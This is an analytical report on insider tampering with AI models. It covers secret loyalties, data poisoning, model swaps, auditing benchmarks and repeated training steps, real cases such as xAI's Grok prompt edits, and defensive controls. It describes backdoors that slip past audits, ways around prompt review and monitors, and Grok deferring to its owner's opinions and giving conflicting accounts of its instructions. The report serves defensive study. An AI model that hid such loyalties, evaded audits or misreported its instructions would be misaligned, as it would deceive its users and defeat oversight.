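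The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when a model had learned its behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% when a model had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On those hardest models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

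White-box tools helped less than the auditing game would suggest. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigating agent often ignored useful tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. These failures are partly the agent's, and a more capable one might avoid them.

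The agent rarely discovered the favoritism towards Anthropic researchers through ordinary conversation. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, in effect reproducing part of its training conversations, which had contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

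Lamerton and Roger had tried a similar technique on their loyal models and found nothing until they knew which politician the models were loyal to. They made 30 attempts from hand-written prompts, while Sheshadri and colleagues' tool automatically produced many varied prompts, which may explain some of the difference in results. Differences in the models and behaviors could explain the rest.

The benchmark overstates auditors' ability in two ways. Every model in it had a planted behavior and the agent knew this, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. The benchmark also allowed the agent ten guesses, but a company can't act on ten suspicions as confidently as on one.

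### Repeating the training steps

Auditors can also check the training process. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Pots* that an auditor repeat individual training steps. Checksums don't help during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

The trainer declares which data and settings went into a step. The auditor loads the checkpoint from just before that step, repeats it with the declared data, and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. To save time, the auditor recalculates only the last layers of the model, which the researchers found to be especially sensitive to poisoned data. The step passes if

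‖W(auditor) − W(trainer)‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The threshold ε allows for the small random variation between two honest runs.

Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed the data was clean but had poisoned part of it. For three of the models, poisoning 10% of a step's examples noticeably increased the distance. The fourth needed 50%, although comparing a few more layers made the check more sensitive. When the trainer also ran up to three secret extra steps, the distance more than tripled. Checking a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it.

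To use this method, the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, because different chips give slightly different results. Detection became less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at once. The method is also poorly suited to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of small models, so the method's performance in a frontier pre-training run is unknown.

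More fundamentally, the check confirms only that the trainer used the declared data. If the poison is in the declared dataset, the auditor repeats the step with the same poison and gets the same result. Repeating steps therefore exposes secret substitutions and undeclared training, but monitoring the data is still necessary to find declared poison. Using both makes poisoning harder to hide, because auditors can inspect the declared data, and training on anything else produces weights that don't match theirs. Declared poison that passes content filters would still get past both.

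Auditors can repeat a random sample of training steps instead of all of them. If they check a fraction r of the steps and an insider needs k dishonest ones, the chance of checking at least one dishonest step is 1 − (1 − r)^k. Assuming that a check always exposes a dishonest step, checking 1% of steps gives a 10% chance of catching an insider who needs 10 dishonest steps and a 63% chance of catching one who needs 100. If checking a step costs a third as much as running it, checking 1% of them would add about 0.3% to the computing bill. The company would also have to save a checkpoint before every step that the auditors chose, without revealing their choices to the people running the training.

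### Whether lasting changes are harder to find

A lasting change tends to be harder to find for someone who can only talk to the model. A prompt edit that affects ordinary answers is visible to thousands of users, while a narrow loyalty planted through training data can go unnoticed even by auditors who suspect that one exists. An insider worried only about detection by customers therefore loses no secrecy by choosing the durable change.

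The order can reverse for a developer that keeps records. The company holds whatever carries a change from one model generation to the next, such as a reused dataset. A dataset that recreates a backdoor in each new model has to be available each time the company trains one, so the evidence lasts at least as long as the effect. A prompt edit that a colleague overwrites after a week may leave nothing to find if the company keeps no change log.

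| Searcher | Prompt edit | Poisoned training data | Late change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Likely to notice broad effects | Unlikely to find a narrow behavior | Unlikely to find a narrow behavior |
| Auditor with the weights but no records | Nothing in the weights to find | Mixed results, depending on the training method | Mixed results, depending on the training method |
| Developer with archived data | Needs a separate change log | Good chance if the examples look harmful and are numerous | Nothing in the data to find |
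| Auditor who repeats training steps | Outside the check | Finds only undeclared data | Promising in small models |

Within one model generation, a late change to the weights comes closest to being both durable and hidden, because nobody can yet reliably interpret the weights and no incriminating dataset need remain. A company that can account for every training step would still have a record to check the weights against.

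Lasting changes are sometimes harder to find and sometimes easier, depending on who is searching and what they have kept, so insiders do not always have to give up secrecy to get durability. No experiment has yet measured durability and detectability in the same models. Neither Lamerton and Roger nor Sheshadri and colleagues continued with ordinary training afterwards to see whether the behaviors that auditors missed were also the ones that lasted.

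The payoff formula gives a rough idea of how much the searcher matters. Suppose a developer samples 100 post-training examples a month, uses a monitor as good as Lamerton and Roger's, and recognizes every poisoned example that the monitor flags. If 3.125% of the data is poisoned, the developer has a 72% chance of finding the poison each month, a discovery rate of 1.26 per month. If only 0.1% is poisoned, the chance is 4% and the rate is 0.04. With a delay of one month and the other illustrative numbers for poisoned data unchanged, the insider can expect about two days of effect in the first case and about three months in the second, compared with just under ten days for the prompt edit.

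An insider can't freely choose the lower share, because the number of examples needed depends on what the model has to learn. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment took about 60,000 examples, which would be 0.1% of a dataset only if the dataset had 60 million examples.

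## Recorded cases of tampering with AI systems

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a durable covert alteration by an insider at an AI company. The confirmed alterations by insiders are two edits to one chatbot's system prompt, and users noticed both quickly. Other insiders have disrupted training or destroyed files, which is different from changing how a model behaves toward its users.

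### The Grok edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, about a week after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. VentureBeat traces the discovery to screenshots from a user called Wyatt Walls. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote on X that an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, and had not asked anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

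xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. It did not name the employee or announce a penalty. Since Grok 3 was so new, the edit was probably only a few days old. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open for users to read. That is fair as a claim about detection, but one employee had still put a political instruction into a live product without a second person's approval. Babuschkin also said that Musk had no part in it. The edit favored Musk, and the only evidence about who wanted it comes from his own company.

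xAI dated the second edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The bot that replies to posts on X began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about HBO's changes of name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, as described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the behavior the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). By the evening of May 15, less than two days after the edit, xAI had restored the earlier prompt and published a statement.

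This time xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but the company said it "was circumvented," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, but did not say who made the change or what happened to them.

The May edit made Grok repeat the claim even in unrelated conversations, so people noticed within hours. Someone who wanted to spread the claim would have done better to limit it to conversations about South Africa, where readers might have taken it for the bot's own view. The edit may also have had unintended side effects. On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this came from the same edit, which reportedly told the bot to distrust "mainstream narratives".

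The bot gave conflicting answers about its instructions. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, it said no, but it told other users that it had been instructed to do so. A model's account of itself is weak evidence either way, and only xAI had the records to settle the matter.

### What became of the promised controls

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

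Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that fed into Grok changed its behavior, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, in some cases without prompting. xAI said it noticed the next morning and that the update had been active for 16 hours, KEYT reported. xAI presented the update as faulty rather than unauthorized, so the incident does not count as tampering, but it does show how the new controls performed.

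The safeguards performed poorly. xAI blamed a few lines of instructions, one of which told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison, a programmer who follows chatbot releases closely, pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so anyone watching the public repository for suspicious edits would have missed it. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. It is unclear whether the promised monitoring team raised the alarm, but 16 hours is a long time for a team that was supposed to work around the clock.

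xAI did keep publishing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that the company regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, with the system prompts included, though Willison (2026) noted that the whole release arrived as a single commit (one recorded change). Outsiders could therefore read the current text but not see who had changed what, or when. Neither release lets outsiders confirm that the published text is the text in service. As for the stricter internal review, the public has only xAI's word that it exists.

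Publishing the prompt also reveals nothing about the weights. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or another change outside the prompt. Routine model updates or different search results could have had the same effect, and nobody outside xAI can tell which did. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for more openness about such controls.

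### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4, released that month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The model then searched X for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

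Several details suggest that this was an accident, although it resembles a secret loyalty because the model deferred to the company's owner. The model showed its searches to the user, which a competent conspirator would have prevented. It also readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and chose "Palestine". When the question was changed from "who do you support" to "who should one support", it ran a broad search and wrote a long comparison.

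Willison guessed that the model looked up Musk's views whenever a question asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance the behavior was unintended. A few days later, xAI gave almost the same explanation and said it had investigated and mitigated the issue. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

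The explanation is plausible, but the behavior alone can't establish it. Deliberately training the model to respect Musk's views would produce the same searches, and so would training it to identify strongly with its maker without anyone thinking through the consequences. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the training data and the instructions given to the people or systems that graded the model's answers, and xAI has released neither. The searches were visible, which is evidence against a competent plot, but the two prompt edits suggest that people who tamper with chatbots are not always subtle.

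xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If Grok's tendency to rely on those beliefs came from training, it stayed in the weights and could return if a later version of the prompt dropped the line.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and in Beijing

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, by Wang and Jin, places the alleged tampering in June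 and July 2024. If those dates are right, ByteDance identified him within about three months, but it did not explain how.

The extent of the damage is disputed. Social media posts claimed that the intern, unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources, had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. The legal press nonetheless described the target as infrastructure for training large language models, as in NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. ByteDance's statement and the press description can both be true if he interfered with a research project on shared machines.

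The intern, Tian Keyu, gave a different account, saying he had shut down another intern's project to free up computing power for other researchers. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese news report that cites Bloomberg. That sum was about 6% of what ByteDance had asked for. Tian has since founded an AI laboratory that raised $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. In 2024, a paper he wrote with the same ByteDance department won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

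An estimate of the penalty in the payoff formula based on this case would be modest, at least for talented people whom investors want to back. However, one case can't show what insiders in general should expect.

According to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), a Beijing engineer deleted 89 terabytes of his company's models and training data to clear server space for personal use, and a court sent him to prison and ordered him to pay damages. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so some details may be inaccurate.

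Neither man altered a model to influence its users. Lasting secrecy would not make this kind of sabotage more effective, because its effect is the lost files or the failed training run. The cases matter mainly because they show that ordinary staff have had enough access to do serious harm and have used it for reasons as petty as a shortage of disk space.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne present one case of data poisoning outside the laboratory as established fact. They write that Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's prompt, put malicious text in public GitHub repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that the text then let users bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, an article Pliny wrote with Marco Figueroa, so the claim comes from the person who would get credit for the attack.

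Anyone can check that the text was public, but outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek trained on it, because the company has not released R1's training data. Even if DeepSeek did train on it, that would not show that the planted text caused the behavior. DeepSeek's chat service could search the web, so the text might have reached the model during a conversation instead of through training. R1 was also easy to manipulate by other means. In January 2025 security researchers at Cisco reported that an automated method had made it comply with all 50 harmful requests in their test. A successful bypass is therefore weak evidence that any particular planted text had an effect.

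The claim is plausible, given how few poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed. Researchers can also test it fairly well, because DeepSeek published R1's weights. They could run the model offline and compare its responses to the planted phrases with its responses to similar phrases that Pliny never published. A large difference would rule out web search and make training the likely explanation. Until someone reports such a test, the claim remains unconfirmed.

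If true, this would be the closest recorded case to a durable alteration, because DeepSeek can't recall the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. But Pliny was an outsider, and he announced what he had done.

### A patient insertion in ordinary software

No AI case shows anyone spending years to place a hidden change, but the xz Utils backdoor does. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it more or less alone. Russ Cox, a software engineer who reconstructed the events from public emails and code changes, dates the first contribution from an account called Jia Tan to October 2021. In 2022 other accounts with little history complained about Collin's slow progress and pressed him to share control. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases.

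In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it about five weeks later, on March 29. He had been testing database software and noticed that remote logins took roughly half a second longer than they should. Linux distributors went back to older versions within days. Nobody has reported an attack that used the backdoor or publicly established who was behind the account.

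The tampering took about 28 months to prepare and lasted five weeks. The new version had reached only test editions and a few fast-moving distributions, not the stable editions that run most servers. It was discovered before the delay in the active-time formula had run out, so its active time on the intended targets was zero.

Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally look. Grok's published prompts had the same weakness in July 2025, when the text that outsiders could inspect was not the text in use. The packaged code was at least readable, and Freund could compare the new version's speed with the old one's. A half-second delay stands out in a program that should behave the same way every time. It is hard to think of an equivalent check for a language model, because its answers vary anyway and nobody can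 read its weights line by line.

Tracing a change to a person would be easier at an AI company than it was in the xz case. The public log recorded every change the xz attacker made, but only under the pseudonym Jia Tan, whereas an employer's log would link changes to a known employee. The attacker risked only an online identity and two years of part-time work, so the xz case probably overstates how willing an employee would be to try the same thing.

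Removal was not quite complete either. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported that dozens of ready-made software images on Docker Hub, a public library, still contained the backdoor because they were built on an affected version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Reusing a poisoned dataset could carry an alteration forward in much the same way.

### Why quick changes dominate the record

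On the points that matter to an insider, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who acted, and with what access | Time to discovery | How it came to light | Reversal | Consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | xAI employee who could edit the live prompt | Probably days | Users read the prompt | xAI removed the line | Public blame, but no name or announced penalty |
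| Grok, May 2025 | Unnamed person who got around prompt review | Hours | Off-topic replies on X | xAI restored the old prompt within two days | None announced |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern with access to training code | Up to about three months | No public explanation | No public details | Dismissal, 500,000 yuan and lost wages |
| Beijing deletion | Engineer with access to company servers | No public details | No public details | No public details | Prison and damages |
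| DeepSeek R1 (unconfirmed) | Outsider using public repositories | Does not apply | The claimant announced it | No recall of downloaded copies | None known |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Trusted volunteer under a false or unknown identity | Five weeks after release | An engineer investigated slow logins | Distributors returned to older versions | None; still unidentified |

The table can include only changes that somebody found and then made public, and clumsy changes are more likely to be found and, once found, to be made public. It therefore doesn't show that insiders prefer quick, clumsy changes.

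The illustrative rates from the payoff formula give a sense of the size of the effect. The chance that someone discovers a change within its first year, before an ordinary event erases it, is

d / (d + e) × (1 − exp(−12(d + e)))

The chance of discovery comes to 67% for the prompt edit and 16% for the poisoned data. Publicity widens the gap, because users who find a strange instruction post a screenshot, whereas a data team that finds a poisoned file tells its managers. If 90% of discovered prompt edits become public and only 10% of discovered poisonings do, the chances of reaching the public record are 60% and 1.6%. If insiders had made equal numbers of both kinds of change, the record would contain about 37 prompt edits for every poisoned dataset.

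An empty record is therefore weak evidence of safety. On the same numbers, if insiders had poisoned about 180 datasets, there would still be a 5% chance that no case had become public. The publicity rates are guesses, and companies might find a serious poisoning harder to keep quiet than the 10% rate implies. But even if half of all discovered poisonings became public, insiders could have poisoned about 35 datasets with the same 5% chance of no case becoming public.

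The ByteDance case gives some support to the assumption that companies stay quiet about tampering. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but commented publicly only in October, after rumors had spread on Chinese social media. Without the rumors, outsiders might never have heard of the incident.

The record also overrepresents xAI, where both confirmed prompt edits happened. The company let users read its prompts, and its bot replied in public, where journalists could collect the results. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their most advanced systems. An unauthorized edit at one of those companies would have been harder to recognize, unless it was as crude as the one in May. Openness does not fully explain xAI's record, however, because by the company's own account one person got around its review, and it promised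 stronger checks afterwards.

None of this is evidence that hidden alterations exist. Banerjee's argument that the models of 2025 were not yet worth the risk would explain the lack of recorded cases equally well, as would the fact that most employees don't sabotage their employers.

Changes that a company's leaders want are the hardest to find in a record of tampering cases. The February and May edits at xAI count as tampering because the company called them unauthorized. If an executive had requested the same wording, it could have passed for company policy and never entered the record.

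## Where defenders should put security effort

Both confirmed alterations were edits to the system prompt, so a developer that planned its security around the recorded cases would mostly guard its system prompt. Researchers who have ranked the threats recommend focusing on other parts of the system, but they disagree about which ones.

### Three rankings

In October 2025, Banerjee ranked ways to give a model a secret loyalty by plausibility. He rates a plainly worded prompt edit low, because the insider would have to change the prompt for every copy of the model and keep colleagues from reading or rewriting it. He also rates pre-training poisoning low, because later training may remove the loyalty, colleagues have more time to find the evidence, and a model early in its training may be too weak to take on a loyalty that needs judgment. He gives his top rating, "very high", to attacks in which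 AI research agents work out new methods for the insider.

In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne ranked data poisoning first, in both pre-training and post-training, and direct tampering with weights lower. They also named model swaps as a concern. Since Banerjee worked on both rankings, the two probably differ largely because they answer different questions. The later ranking covers every kind of integrity attack, by outsiders as well as insiders, and a crude backdoor counts as a success. Souly and colleagues needed so few documents to plant a backdoor that public web text may be a good place for one, even if it is a poor place to plant a loyalty.

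Forethought sorts companies by what they prevent. A company on Plan A stops anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely used model, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. A company on Plan B does all of this except record the data. A company on Plan C only audits the finished model, and Forethought suspected that frontier companies were on Plan C in January 2026.

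| Route | Banerjee, October 2025 | Banerjee and Aarne, 2026 | Forethought, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt edit | Low | Not ranked | Prevented under Plans A and B |
| Model swap | Difficult, with a high chance of capture | A concern, below data poisoning | Probably the easiest route under Plan C |
| Post-training poisoning | Low to high, depending on the method | Primary | Main subject |
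| Pre-training poisoning | Low | Primary | Covered with other poisoning |
| Attack run by AI research agents | Very high | A future threat from misaligned AI | The stage at which poisoning could become catastrophic |

Forethought would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan C gets only 5%, even though Forethought considers it the most dangerous of the three, because machine learning research can't stop someone from swapping a model by replacing a file. Preventing that takes ordinary security engineering. Forethought regards Plan B as a stopgap, but gives it the largest share because companies are most likely to be on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and because the risk there is higher than under Plan A.

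The one real disagreement between the rankings is about how hard it would be for an insider to replace the approved model. Banerjee thought in 2025 that this would be quite difficult, and that an insider would do better to persuade colleagues to approve an altered model. Forethought thinks a swap is probably easy unless the developer has taken steps to prevent it. Both are outsiders' guesses about internal controls, and the answer may differ between companies. A developer can test this with little effort by asking a trusted team to try replacing a test model with a harmless variant and seeing who notices.

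For harder questions, Forethought proposes a contest in which one team alters a model and another tries to detect or remove the change. The organizers hold the defenders' methods fixed and give the attackers more access until the attackers win, then let the defenders respond. If the defenders still lose, the organizers add security measures one at a time, such as hiding the details of the data filter from the attackers. The results would give a company some evidence of how much each measure helps before the company pays for it.

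### Advantages that defenders may have

Kwon and colleagues recommend several defenses but don't rank the routes. They want developers to include tests for loyalty to particular principals in their audits, and not to automatically trust anyone, including executives, with the training process. They urge governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get evaluation tools from someone other than the company being evaluated. They also want researchers to build and share deliberately altered test models. Because sharing these models is risky, one member of the group would publish the models and findings but not the method for making them.

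In May 2026 Banerjee gave five reasons secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. The claim is comparative, and he was not confident that companies had the necessary logging and monitoring in place.

His most concrete reason is that few principals are worth worrying about. He counts roughly 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, and another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority insiders. At the 1,000 conversations per name assumed earlier, an auditor could test the 25 in 25,000 conversations, while testing 2,000 insiders would take 2 million. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* partly supports this. For one model in its experiment, the true principal's name produced more than twice as many apparent hits as any innocent politician's, so it would probably stand out from a list of 25. But some combinations of technique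 and model size revealed nothing even when the auditor tested the true principal's name.

Banerjee also expects loyalties to differ between companies, so models from three developers could check one another's work. He thinks this could fail if one actor compromised every company, or if one company pulled so far ahead that no rival's model could check its models' work. He thinks the second is more likely than not. Poisoned public text is another problem, because several companies may collect the same pages.

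Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, because a researcher who loses their job and faces prosecution will find a second attempt much harder. This holds only if the company can identify the attacker and wants to remove them. A foreign intelligence service can recruit somebody else, as Banerjee partly concedes, and a chief executive who is the attacker is unlikely to dismiss himself.

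Banerjee expects attackers to rely on AI research agents, so an insider would have to write down what they want. Defenders could then monitor the messages people send to AI systems, which should stay readable even if the agents' own work does not. But an insider who edits a prompt by hand doesn't need an agent, and one whose job includes testing for backdoors has an innocent reason to ask an agent for help. Automated monitors would also have to do most of the reading, since staff see so few of the transcripts.

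His last, tentative argument is that a company with the same skill and computing power as the attacker could plant loyalties in its own test models, learn what traces they leave and search for those traces in other models. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark suggests that this depends heavily on guessing the attacker's training method, since their auditing agent did more than twice as well on models trained one way as on models trained another.

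### Matching controls to lifetimes

Banerjee and Aarne divide the defenses into four approaches. Infrastructure security keeps unauthorized people and changes out of the systems that build and run a model. Data auditing filters the training text and records its origin. Model auditing examines the trained model, ideally at every checkpoint. AI control uses monitoring, narrow tasks and isolation to limit the damage in case the model is compromised anyway. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped and AI control the least mature.

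None of the four works equally well against every alteration. A company can undo a prompt edit or a model swap within minutes or hours once somebody notices, so effort is best spent on detecting these changes. For the prompt, this means keeping a change log tied to named accounts. Banerjee would give safety staff access to the prompt and the log. For the weights, it means signing each approved version and regularly checking that the servers are running it. Banerjee and Aarne would like the check to use dedicated hardware and a second person to authorize each release.

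These measures use little computing power, but they slow people down. Requiring two people to approve every prompt change could delay an urgent correction at night. A company could shorten the delay by letting one person restore any previously approved version, while still requiring two people to approve new text.

A signature on a model's weights confirms only that the file in service is the approved one. If an insider altered the model before approval, the altered version will pass the check. A prompt log also misses instructions that reach the model from other code, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

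Because covert changes to a model can last, the evidence needed to trace them must last too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for changes to a dataset, and separate copies in different places. Records for web text should include the source address and time of collection, and records for AI-written text should name the model that wrote it, because traits pass most easily between models with the same base. Outside data vendors need to supply a record of who handled the data, but researchers have not yet found a good way for them to prove it.

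Keeping all the training data takes much less storage than keeping the weights from every training step. Banerjee and Aarne's example model has 5 trillion weights and trains on 100 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, the text would fill about 400 terabytes. At two bytes a weight, one copy of the model would take 10 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 training steps would take a million terabytes. Twenty copies spread over the run would need only 200 terabytes. The step count and byte sizes are assumptions, and a checkpoint that engineers can resume training from takes more space, but the gap between the data and the step-by-step copies is large enough that other plausible values wouldn't close it.

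Those twenty copies matter because the company can restart training from them. Suppose an insider poisons a year-long run in month nine and someone finds out in month twelve. With a clean copy from month eight, the company repeats four months of training instead of twelve. But it can trust that copy only if its data provenance records show when the poison arrived. Without a clean copy or provenance records, Banerjee and Aarne warn, a company might have to restart the whole run at a financially catastrophic cost.

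| Change | Controls that fit | Main cost | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Change log, second approver, fast rollback | Slower changes | Instructions from other code; edits that leaders approve |
| Model swap | Signed weights, checks in service | Engineering work; slower releases | Tampering before approval |
| Late weight change | Records of training jobs, repeated steps, recent checkpoints | Storage and computing | Changes that appear in the records as legitimate work |
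| Post-training poisoning | Several approvers, retained data, named authors | Slower research | Examples that look harmless |
| Pre-training poisoning | Source records, filters, restart points | Storage; loss of good text to filters | A few hundred documents among billions |

Secrecy about the filters would also make poisoning harder. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no single employee understands every stage of filtering. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still understand the whole system. An insider among those few would be better placed to carry out poisoning than before.

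### Executives and compromised monitors

Most of these controls depend on the honesty of the people running them, and executives can often override the controls. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden jump in capability, when control of the systems is worth the most.

Adding approvers helps less if they all answer to the same person. Suppose each of three approvers has a 50% chance of refusing an improper request. If they decide independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one refuses. If all three follow one manager's lead, that chance falls to 50%. An approver outside the executive's chain of command therefore adds more protection than another subordinate, and a copy of the logs that the executive cannot delete adds more than a second copy in the same department.

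Employees who are willing to object are another safeguard, and insider controls can weaken it. Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Whatever the merits of that dispute, monitoring that exposes a saboteur can also expose an employee trying to warn outsiders. A company could protect such employees by letting them report concerns to an independent body and by having someone other than management judge whether a disclosure was improper.

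Automated monitors are a separate weak point. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples put a backdoor into a safety classifier while reducing its performance too little for ordinary testing to expose the change. An insider who controlled a monitor could hide changes to every model it monitors. Banerjee recommends using several monitors that differ in ability and training, and strictly limiting who may test them, since an insider with free access could practice until a change went unnoticed. He adds that limiting access has a drawback, because more users would find more of a monitor's faults.

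Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known bad examples to test whether a filter still works. If an insider had weakened a filter so that it caught only 90% of poisoned text, 20 planted examples would reveal the problem 88% of the time. But the test would miss the change if the insider had made the filter let through only one kind of text, and the testers never planted that kind.

### An illustration of how to divide the effort

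Defenders can use the payoff formula to compare controls by how many months of effect each one prevents. The comparison here uses the earlier illustrative numbers and adds a third route, a model swap with a 90% chance of working, no delay, a discovery rate of 0.1 a month and an erasure rate of 0.42 a month, which corresponds to about five releases a year. None of these numbers were measured at a real company.

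| Improvement | Monthly discovery rate | Months of effect before | After | Saved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster discovery of prompt edits | 2 to 4 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faster discovery of poisoned data | 0.02 to 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Daily checks of the weights in service | 0.1 to 30 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 1.7 |

At equal harm and equal cost, improving the discovery of poisoned data is a better use of security effort than improving the discovery of prompt edits, unless insiders attempt prompt edits more than about 16 times as often as they attempt to poison data. The public record is too skewed towards prompt edits for a company to judge whether its insiders do so.

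Harm and cost shift the threshold in proportion. The number of prompt edits per poisoning at which the two improvements are equally worthwhile is

16 × (monthly harm from poisoned data / monthly harm from a prompt edit) × (cost of the prompt control / cost of the data control)

If the prompt edit does five times as much harm per month because it affects every user, the threshold falls to about 3. If instead the poisoned model does ten times as much harm per month because it writes insecure code for banks, the threshold rises to about 160. If the data control costs ten times as much as the prompt control, the threshold falls to 1.6, so a company should price both controls before it follows the ranking.

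Returns also diminish. Once data discovery reaches 0.1 a month, raising it by the same amount again saves only about 0.5 months per attempt, and the threshold drops from 16 to about 4. A company that has neither control should therefore probably start with the data and then divide its effort.

The table assumes instant repair, so it leaves out the value of restart points. Suppose a clean replacement for a poisoned model takes four months without good restart points and one month with them. Restart points would then save about 0.17 months per attempt at the original discovery rate and 0.24 at the higher one, where the company discovers more poisonings and so has more models to repair. Both figures are larger than the saving from faster discovery of prompt edits.

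### When insiders switch routes

These savings assume that insiders keep using the same route after the company strengthens it. An insider who had access to all three routes and ignored the risk of punishment would choose poisoned data, at 2.8 months. Daily weight checks alone would save nothing, because the insider was not planning a swap. Better data discovery alone would save 1.1 months, because the insider would switch to the swap. Doing both would save 2.0 months, so weight checks save another 0.9 months once the company has improved data discovery.

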